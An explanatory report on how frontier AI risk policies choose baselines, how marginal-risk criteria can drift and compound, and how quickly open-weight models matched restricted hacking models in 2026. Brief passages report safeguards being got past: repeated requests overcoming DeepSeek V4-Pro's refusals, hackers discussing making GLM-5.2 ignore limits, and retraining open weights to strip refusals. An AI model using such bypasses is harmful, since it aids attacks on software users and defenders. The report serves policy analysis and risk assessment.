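# Baseline drift and one-way ratchets as AI capabilities diffuse

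## What a marginal criterion compares, and how its baseline moves

Before each release, companies that build the most capable AI models have to decide whether the new model is too dangerous to offer, or safe enough with safeguards, which are measures such as refusals, monitoring and security that limit a model's misuse, theft or misbehaviour. They consider large dangers, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological or chemical weapon, helping criminals attack critical infrastructure, or acting on its own against its operators' wishes. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first company policies on such risks in late 2023. By October 2025 thirteen organisations had one, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), and governments had begun to write their own rules.

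Any such policy needs a criterion for "too dangerous", which can be absolute or marginal. An absolute criterion judges a model by its total risk, whatever else exists, while a marginal criterion judges it by the risk it adds to a baseline. The baseline is the state of the world, tools or models with which the assessor compares the new model. If a chatbot can explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium, an assessor using an absolute criterion has to estimate how likely the chatbot is to contribute to an outbreak and how many people would die. Under a marginal criterion, the assessor only has to find out how much better a person does with the chatbot than with, say, a search engine and a textbook. Specialists call that improvement uplift.

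Other chatbots will change more by next year than search engines will. If assessors count existing AI models among the things people already have, each release makes the next one look less dangerous by comparison, and the criterion loosens although nobody has rewritten it. This loosening is baseline drift. It affects a floating baseline, which includes whatever AI models are available on the day of assessment (some writers say "post-AI"). An anchored baseline is fixed to a chosen date or a chosen kind of source, so new AI releases do not move it.

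Some of the baseline's movement is also permanent. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. Releasing weights is therefore a one-way ratchet, meaning that later decisions can extend the change but not reverse it.

### Why assessors prefer differences

Older industries use absolute criteria, meaning that they estimate a risk and compare it with a number chosen beforehand. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Many regulators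 require risk between two such limits to be "as low as reasonably practicable". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that under this rule an operator may stop reducing risk only when the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

AI developers cannot supply an estimate of the absolute probability of a catastrophe. Aircraft engineers have records of how often parts fail, but there are no such records for AI-assisted pandemics. Williams and colleagues note in a footnote that catastrophic outcomes are rare and context-dependent, with little empirical evidence about them, but that a comparison can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain.

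A model's relative effect on risk can be easier to estimate than the absolute risk. The yearly risk from some kind of attack is R = A × p × H, where A is the number of attempts, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H the average harm when one does. An absolute estimate needs all three, and for an engineered disease all three are close to guesswork. If a new model changes only p, then A and H cancel, and the risk with the model divided by the risk without it equals the new p divided by the old p. Researchers can estimate that ratio by giving one group of volunteers the model and another group only the baseline tools, and setting both a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task.

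The same advantage applies in a more ordinary case. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) considers organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. The true outcomes needed to score either one may come late, cost too much or never become known, and people often regard the old process as safe merely by convention, but the organisation can still compare the two.

However, the cancellation fails if the model also leads more people to try, which changes A. It also yields only a ratio, so even if we learn that a model raises a risk by a tenth, we can't tell from that whether the risk was tolerable to begin with.

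### A tool from the argument over open models

Engineers in nuclear energy and transport were comparing new risks with old ones long before chatbots existed. In AI, the idea took hold during a debate about open-weight models. In 2023, some researchers showed that these models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing pandemics. Others replied that the same information was on the internet. Both groups were right, but they were answering different questions. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a policy brief in which Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others urged people to consider the marginal risk of open models relative to closed models or pre-existing technologies.

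Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues gave the fuller statement in February 2024, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They defined marginal risk as the additional risk to society from open models relative to pre-existing technologies, closed models or other relevant reference points, and set out six steps for assessing it. The analyst names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have; describes the risk that exists without open models; describes the defences that exist without them; gives evidence of the risk that open models add; considers how hard it would be to defend against that added risk; and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

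They then assessed seven published studies of misuse against this standard and found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show an increase in risk. They also worked through two cases. For automated discovery of software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged it considerable, because a non-expert could use an open model to produce pictures of a specific person, and restrictions built into the model were easy to remove. Both judgements concern the models of early 2024. Several of the 25 authors worked for companies with a stake in open release, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the second judgement does not seem to serve that interest.

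Kapoor and colleagues offered marginal risk as a standard of evidence. They said explicitly that it was not a complete framework for release decisions, because it cannot weigh benefits against risks, account for dangers nobody has thought of, or coordinate the different parties. They also noted that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. The companies and lawmakers who later adopted marginal risk used it to decide whether a model may be released, which it was not designed to do.

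### The choice of baseline

"Relative to what?" has at least five answers in current use.

Human performance is the most intuitive baseline. Engineers of automated vehicles speak of a "positive risk balance", which *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) explains as a statistical demonstration that the vehicle drives better than people do. Human drivers improve slowly, so this baseline is nearly fixed. For a task like programming or laboratory planning, the baseline would move if "a human" came to mean a human using the current year's AI tools.

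An assessor can also use the world at a past date as the baseline, such as the models and tools of 2023. If the date or the list of tools excludes modern AI systems, this is a pre-AI baseline, such as the tools available in 2021. Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, found that developers do not consistently specify whether their baselines include AI.

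The developer's own previous model is a convenient baseline because the developer already has it and can run identical tests on it and the new model. The developer alone also decides how fast this baseline moves.

A rival's model is harder to use as a baseline because the assessor has to judge the abilities and safeguards of a system that someone else controls. Williams and colleagues found comparisons of this kind in at least six company policies, but doubt that companies can make that judgment reliably. The least careful competitor moves this baseline for everyone.

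The last baseline is the best open-weight model. Its advantage as evidence is that any assessor can download it and test it with the safeguards removed. Microsoft's policy, for example, includes "currently available open-weights models" among the tools with which it compares a new model. How fast this baseline rises depends on the lag between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. The baseline only rises, because nobody can recall open weights. An older legal rule, the published-information exemption, is similar in that it lifts legal control from information once it is public.

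Some companies don't say clearly which of these they mean. Amazon's policy refers to uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search", which may or may not include other AI models. Meta's February 2025 policy reserved its highest risk level for a model without which the threat scenario would not occur. Read literally, this is the loosest test, because if two models can each enable the same attack, removing either one would not prevent it, so neither qualifies.

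### Twelve releases at ten per cent

Suppose a rule allows each release to add at most 10% to the current risk. The first release can raise the risk to 1.1 times its starting level, the second to 1.21 times, and the nth to 1.1ⁿ times. Twelve releases can therefore raise it to about 3.1 times its starting level, even though each one passes the rule. No company has published a percentage limit like this, and the policies instead use words like "small" and "meaningfully". But any allowance above zero compounds in the same way.

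With an anchored baseline the allowance is 10% of the original risk, once, for the whole series. The total may never exceed 1.1. This holds only if the assessor counts everything that will be available after the release, old models included. If the assessor instead compares each new model, alone, with the fixed world of the past, and the risks of different models add up, then each may contribute its own tenth and the total grows in a straight line. The largest totals that the three versions permit, as multiples of the starting risk, are these:

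| Releases | Floating baseline | Anchored baseline, all models counted together | Anchored baseline, each model judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 1.10 | 1.80 |
| 12 | 3.14 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| 24 | 9.85 | 1.10 | 3.40 |

These figures are upper limits, not forecasts. Many releases would add much less risk than the rule allows, and a model that merely duplicates another may add none. A probability also can't keep growing by a tenth forever. Still, a rule that allows risk to triple does not limit it in the way most readers of a safety policy would expect.

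A floating baseline also favors small steps. A model that would raise the risk by 50% fails the test. If its developer releases four intermediate versions first, each of the five steps adds about 8.5%, and all five pass. Eight steps of about 9% would double the risk. This can happen without any intent to evade the test, since software companies release frequent modest updates anyway. Comparing each release with the state of the world a year earlier would reduce the effect by holding growth in risk to 10% a year, however many releases there were, but the risk could still grow indefinitely.

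Risk can rise faster when several developers count one another's models in the baseline. Suppose four companies each make three releases a year, and each release adds 10% to the current risk. Each company's own releases account for a factor of 1.33, but after all twelve the risk is 3.1 times its starting level. If the four companies each made a release on the same day, measured against the same baseline, they would add 40% together, though no assessor would have seen more than 10%. Williams and colleagues compare the gradual version to a frog in slowly heating water.

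### A true estimate and a failed limit

All twelve assessors may have measured correctly and reported honestly. Each assessed only what one release adds, given everything else, and their combined answers do not set a limit on the total.

A developer's marginal risk can be far smaller than the total risk, as an exchange under the forum post *marginal risk is bs* shows. The post argues that marginal risk, once institutions adopt it, excuses unacceptable risk-taking. One commenter thought that with three to ten leading developers, any one developer's share should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A reply supposed three developers, each with an independent risk of 80%. If that is the risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. With one fewer developer, the chance is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. Each company can therefore truthfully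 report that its own presence adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirty-first of the total, even though catastrophe is almost certain. The 80% figure is exaggerated for effect, but in general, the more the risks overlap, the smaller each developer's marginal risk looks beside the total.

The marginal criterion is right for a single decision with the rest of the world held fixed. If the other models are available regardless, withholding one more that adds no risk protects nobody, and the public loses whatever good it would have done. But under a floating baseline, other developers can cite today's release to justify their own later ones, so part of its effect on total risk comes through the releases it makes permissible. An assessor who leaves that out underestimates even the marginal risk. How much this matters depends on whether those later releases would have happened anyway, which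 is an empirical question and usually a hard one.

Ziosi and colleagues list baseline drift among the field's unsolved problems. Companies choose different baselines, the baselines shift, and absolute risk across the industry could rise undetected. Under the company policies that Ziosi and colleagues reviewed, companies also mostly decide about one risk at a time and leave the total risk implicit.

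### Threshold, safeguards, baseline

Parts of a policy other than its baseline can also weaken, and it is easy to mistake this for baseline drift. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, described the usual policy structure in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025). A capability threshold marks an ability that could enable extreme harm if the developer deployed the model without further safeguards. When a model crosses the threshold, this triggers a separate judgement about whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable.

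Suppose a policy sets a threshold at giving a novice "significant help" towards a biological weapon, and requires strict safeguards for any model that crosses it. A company could still release such a model with weak safeguards in three ways. It could change the threshold so that only expert-level help counts. It could keep the threshold but require weaker safeguards above it, arguing that a competitor has none. Or it could count as "help" only what the model offers beyond other models already on the market, in which case the model never crosses the threshold.

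When a company edits a threshold, the change appears in the next version of the document, where critics can find it. Lowering safeguards requires a decision, which OpenAI's policy, for example, commits the company to announcing. A floating baseline loosens a company's obligations without any edit to the document or decision by that company. Fixing one part of a policy also leaves the other parts free to change. In mid-2025, according to the Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments but kept a provision for reconsidering its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones.

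### When the baseline falls

The current risk can also fall, and then a floating baseline tightens. Two of the six steps in Kapoor and colleagues' framework concern defence, and they expected AI to help by improving the detection of disinformation and by finding flaws in software before attackers do. In the example of the 10% rule, suppose that improved defences cut the current risk by 5% between one release and the next. Twelve releases then multiply the risk by about 1.7 instead of 3.1. If defences cut it by a little over 9% each time, it stays the same. Better defences are the only way to reduce the risk from open-weight models, since nobody can withdraw the models.

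An anchored baseline works badly when the background risk falls. Suppose vaccines or tighter controls on laboratory suppliers halve the risk of some attack. A limit of 1.1 times the old risk is then 2.2 times the current risk, so developers could more than double the current risk without breaking the rule. The obvious fix is a baseline that can fall but never rise.

### The railway version

French railway engineers have used a similar principle for decades. It is called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), and it requires that any new system should be at least as safe as the one before it. Tchiehe and Gauthier (2017), in *Classification of Risk Acceptability and Risk Tolerability Factors*, note that this makes the present level of safety a minimum requirement. French law calls the principle GAME, with "equivalent" in place of "as good". *White Paper Machine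 Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) links it to the common method of risk assessment that the European Union prescribes for changes to railways, and STRMTG's *GAME Implementation guide for automated road transport systems (ARTS)* extends it to driverless road transport.

GAMAB is a marginal criterion, and its baseline moves. Why does it not drift like the others? Part of the answer is the size of the allowance. A new railway may add nothing to the risk of the old, and a tenth of nothing does not compound. (In practice a zero allowance is only as good as the measurement. A trial that cannot detect differences below 10% amounts to an allowance of 10%.)

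*Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), published by STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ropeways and guided transport, sets strict rules for choosing the comparator. The decree it interprets refers to the existing level of safety, a lower bar than the safest level anywhere, but also requires builders to consider developments in good engineering practice and operating experience. The comparator must therefore have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect, and STRMTG prefers one that entered service recently. The builder must list every point where standards have since moved on, and either close the gap or justify it. A builder cannot get permission to operate by matching a system with an unsatisfactory record. The baseline therefore rises as standards and good examples improve.

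A new tram line saves lives by taking people out of their cars, which are more dangerous than trams. STRMTG forbids builders from counting those lives as a credit against a less safe tram, because this would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. An AI developer who points to the least protected model on the market is asking for much the same credit.

The analogy is limited because a railway inspector compares the new line with a good one, whose existence leaves the public no worse off, whereas an AI assessor with a floating baseline compares the new model with the most dangerous thing available, which stays available afterwards. GAMAB also does not cap the total number of accidents, because ten lines, each as safe as the last, will have more accidents than one. GAMAB also needs a comparable system. Where an innovation has no counterpart and no established standard covers it, STRMTG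 requires an explicit analysis showing that the system meets a safety objective set beforehand. That criterion is absolute, or close to it, and one would expect the rules to apply it to a technology whose abilities are new.

### What the developers' association concluded

In a 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, described the strengths and weaknesses of both options without choosing between them. Static standards, set at a date such as 2023 and never adjusted, are consistent and clear. But they "could handicap development" if other actors proceed with weaker safeguards, companies may be unable to maintain them without industry-wide or international standards, and they ignore changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. Marginal assessments respond to a changing world, but they may allow "risk creep",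 in which many small increases in risk, each below the threshold, add up to a large one. An irresponsible developer can also shift the baseline for all the others.

The main objection to a static baseline is that it puts a company at a disadvantage if no one else keeps to it. That objection would largely disappear if every developer were bound to the same baseline, and the remaining problem, that the threat changes, calls for occasional revision. The objection to a floating baseline, however, gets worse as more companies adopt it, because each one adds steps to the drift. The Forum tentatively suggested that developers commit to standards as stringent as the current industry-wide baseline and share enough information about their safeguards to make the comparison possible. Sharing would help, but the commitment would only hold each company to the level of the others, so a company could weaken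 its standards if the others weakened theirs.

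## Hacking ability in 2026: from a restricted model to open weights

During 2026 several groups of researchers measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in one dangerous ability, hacking.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a selected group of organisations, because it was unusually good at breaking into software. Under Project Glasswing, the organisations used the model to find and repair flaws in their own products, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. In November the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of a model that does about as well as Mythos Preview's successor in simulated attacks.

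### What Anthropic held back

A hacker has to find a weakness in a program (discovery) and then work out an input that uses it to cause a crash or take control of the machine (exploitation). Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploitation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts scores from about fifteen hacking benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) on a single scale, the Cyber ECI. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was about three months ahead.

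The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library, and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it.

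The public had to wait nine weeks for a model of the same class. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, as the company explained in its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Mythos 5 was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Later in June the US government restricted both new models to citizens and Anthropic suspended Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a newsletter item from DeepLearning.AI. One day later the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. (Anthropic has since brought out Fable 5.1 and 5.2.)

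### Two estimates for hacking

In July the British government's AI Security Institute published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail frontier models at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the lag at four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The four-month gap is based on 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering. The easiest suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest require ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February.

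The seven-month figure comes from tests of longer attacks on simulated networks. One network imitates a company with about 20 machines, and the attacker has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the study, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older than V4-Pro and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

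"Four to seven months" is therefore the spread between two kinds of test, not a margin of error. AISI puts less weight on the test networks because it has few of them. A model that stalls halfway through one may lack hacking skill, or it may only be bad at long tasks. The networks were also undefended. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

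At the developers' list prices, a full-length run on a network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about seventy times for the price of one Claude run, and so may accept its lower chance of success on each attempt.

CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, also tested GLM-5.2. CAISI judged that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

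By October Z.ai had a stronger model, GLM-5.3. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, found that it matched the Cyber ECI scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On the same index, the interval for Mythos Preview's lead ran from 3 to 13 months, so a month either way in the GLM-5.3 estimate means little. The index pools many tests, so it depends less on the quirks of any one. However, it relies partly on scores that AI companies report for their own models, and some of the older benchmarks have become too easy to separate the leaders.

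4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* summarises a study that instead rates tasks by how long they take human professionals. In that study, GLM-5, from February 2026, was 5.7 months behind. Such different methods all give a lag of about half a year, which is reassuring. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and models, so their results do not show whether the lag grew or shrank between July and October.

### Counting the months

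Researchers measure the lag by taking the best open-weight model's score and finding when closed models first reached it. Epoch AI does this for general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (Emberson, 2025) reports an average gap of about 7 points on the index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The earlier average covers almost three years and the later one only January to May 2026, so the extra month is weak evidence that the lag is growing.

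For each day in the period, Edwards and Emberson take the best open model so far and find the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculate the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They count an open model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and when they instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

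For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That is slightly above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and below Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November 2025 (153.5), so on central estimates it had not caught up with a model five months older. But its plausible range runs from 148.4 to 159.3 and Gemini's from 150.8 to 161.4, so the two may well count as level under the generous rule. The rule also makes it easier for an open model to count as having caught up when there are fewer results for it, because its range is then wider.

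A "four-month lag" also doesn't show how long a leading company needed to build its lead. Edwards and Emberson compare the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Public benchmarks pose a further problem, because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones. It sets a series of score thresholds for each benchmark and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek R1 passed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such measurements, the recent lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

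The authors suspect that developers of open models train more towards the tests, and that the gap in real work is even larger. If so, public benchmarks make the baseline look higher than it is. However, some private benchmarks may overstate the gap. Outside companies often host the open models for private tests, and faulty hosting can lower the models' scores. OpenAI also had access to part of one private benchmark, which may have raised the scores of closed models. AISI used its own tasks and still found a lag of only four to seven months, so the lag in hacking may really be shorter than in general reasoning.

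These measurements cannot include a closed model that nobody outside the company has tested. Edwards and Emberson point out that their index leaves out any model with too few public scores, and that the leading companies do not always release their best models. The true lag between what exists and what anyone can download is therefore longer than the published one. For judging a restriction, though, it is more useful to measure the lag from the day defenders first get the model, because an ability that sits unused inside a company gives them no time to prepare.

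The estimates so far, with the newest from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, are these:

| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Emberson | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
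| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking tasks and simulated networks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro against earlier closed models, December 2026 | 93 days |

### Why the followers keep up

Training a model to a given level gets cheaper every year, because better algorithms and data achieve more with each arithmetic operation. In the data that Edwards and Emberson published, GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scored 126 in March 2023. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took a little over a quarter as many and scored 148. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 took eleven times as many operations as Kimi K2.5, though it marks this figure as speculative. GPT-5 scored only 2 points higher. A company that arrives half a year late can apparently come close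 to the same score at a small fraction of the cost.

Followers also learn from what others publish. Z.ai, for example, published a technical report covering its models from GLM-130B (2022) to GLM-4 (Interconnects, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Published weights help more, because they let the next developer skip the most expensive stage of training. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*, Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, in which a developer trains a finished base model on particular kinds of task. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so another group with enough computing power could have tried the same thing.

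In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer gets many of the solutions that the stronger model's owner paid to discover, for only the price of the queries. Developers seldom disclose how much they do this, so it is hard to estimate how much distillation contributes to the catch-up. A restriction like the one on Mythos Preview should hinder distillation, because fewer people can collect the answers.

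Hacking depends on distillation less than many other skills do. An exploit either works or fails, so a model can learn from its own attempts without copying another model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 this way, by letting it practise in controlled environments. Keeping Mythos Preview from rivals could not have prevented this training.

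### Parity in November

If open models trail by six to seven months, they should have matched Mythos Preview between 7 October and 7 November 2026. This forecast assumes a constant lag, but a measured lag only shows which past closed models today's open ones resemble. AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

There was a decent argument that open models would take longer to match Mythos Preview, which was seven months ahead of the trend. If open models had kept following the old trend at their usual distance, they would have needed those seven months on top of the usual lag and reached parity around May 2027.

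GLM-5.3 was an early hint that it would come sooner. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August, it reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Epoch AI had already judged CyberGym close to its maximum useful score, so a lead there means little. On the harder ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 trailed both models. Lee and Barry's estimate is also inconclusive, because six to seven months before mid-October is mid-March to mid-April, a period that includes Mythos Preview's debut.

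Better evidence came on 8 December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's newest model with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. The two models did about equally well, and neither completed AISI's hardest network. Moonshot had offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October and published the weights in November. Mythos 5 is slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by November at the latest, about seven months after the restriction began. This was within the forecast period, towards its late end.

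The comparison was also fair to Mythos 5. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that both models had the same tools and that AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards. AISI tested Kimi as released, and Kimi refused nothing. A successful run cost about $42. One of the networks had antivirus software on every machine and no weak login methods, which is better protection than many small companies have. Still, three networks are a small sample, and success there does not prove that Kimi is as good as Mythos 5 at other tasks, such as writing browser exploits.

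Under a marginal criterion with a floating baseline, this changes the result for the same ability. A developer comparing Mythos Preview with the best open-weight model in April would have found a large difference. The developer of an equally able model would find almost none in December, although the ability is as dangerous as before.

A steady lag has a further consequence. If open and closed models improve at the same pace, the gap between them stays at, say, 8 index points. A rule that tolerates a gap of 8 points will then tolerate it at any height, and never stop a release. (Index points are not a measure of risk, but the argument is the same for any scale on which both keep climbing.)

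### Safeguards before and after

Z.ai initially treated GLM-5.3 as dangerous, giving selected security partners access first and announcing a two-week delay before publishing the weights. It published them on 25 August, three days earlier than planned, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after that. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploitation.

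It is too early to tell whether either American company will drop that requirement now that an open model has caught up with Mythos 5. Moonshot's weights have been public only since November, and AISI's comparison is from December. The companies have a reason to consider it, because safeguards also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face, which hosts open models, investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, safeguards on the leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. But this is a reason to relax safeguards only on what open models can already do. Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's most capable model, and the safeguards on newer ones still protect whatever lead remains.

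Attackers can choose the least protected model, so they gain even if every closed developer keeps its safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusals. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing in June how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to ignore its limits (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

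### What half a year buys

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that open models had made the dispute over restricting Mythos pointless. The intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had just urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks, and Uren took this to mean that its agencies no longer believed anyone could keep such abilities from malicious users. The agencies are probably right about that, but the delay could still have been useful. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar.

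Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models including Mythos Preview did the equivalent of a year's testing for weaknesses in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers. The flaws these companies found and repaired stay fixed, so a temporary restriction can have a permanent benefit.

The size of that benefit depends on how many flaws remain. If a program contains a limited number that a model of this level can find, defenders with a six-month start can remove most of them before the open model is released. The meagre result for curl suggests that this can happen. But programmers keep introducing new flaws as they add code, and the next generation of models will find subtler ones. Defenders would then need a new head start with every generation, and by AISI's measurements the head start in 2026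 was shorter than through most of 2025.

A repair also has to reach the user within the lag. Firefox's developers publish their fixes before most users receive the update, and a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 such fixes in a controlled test, and it produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The more flaws defenders repair in public, the more of these hints they give attackers, unless they also shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it.

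In October 2026, a wave of critical flaws came to light within weeks and badly strained defenders. Some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) sees overworked emergency teams as a sign that the system is working, because more people and money are going into repairs, but expects the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off.

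Not all defenders can move that fast. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a disagreement between Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI. Delangue holds that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang changes its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Each seems right about a different kind of victim. A browser that updates itself can benefit from a six-month lag, but a hospital whose machines have gone years without updates gains almost nothing unless someone uses those months to replace or disconnect them.

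## OpenAI's gpt-oss: a release judged against existing open models

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two text-only models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone run and modify them. The larger model did nearly as well on standard benchmarks as o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI sold at the time, and it ran on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. One of the reasons OpenAI published for thinking the release safe was that people could already download other models with nearly the same abilities in biology.

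### What OpenAI asked

Under OpenAI's risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches "High" capability in biology if it can meaningfully help novices make known biological threats. The policy compares this help with what 2021 tools offered, so its baseline is anchored. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, as released, was below High in biology, in hacking and in the ability to speed up AI research.

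For an open-weight model that is not enough, because an attacker who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests or to get better at dangerous tasks. OpenAI therefore asked whether such an attacker could bring gpt-oss-120b up to High in biology or hacking. It also applied a marginal criterion with a floating baseline, asking whether the release would "significantly advance the frontier of biological capabilities in open foundation models".

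Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They retrained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. OpenAI did not release these versions. This was an advance in method, because developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the unmodified model refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about what an attacker could make of it.

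### The scores

Wallace and colleagues compared the biology version with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High, and with three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared it with human experts. These are the results on their four main biology tests:

| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
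|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on the stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Level with all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
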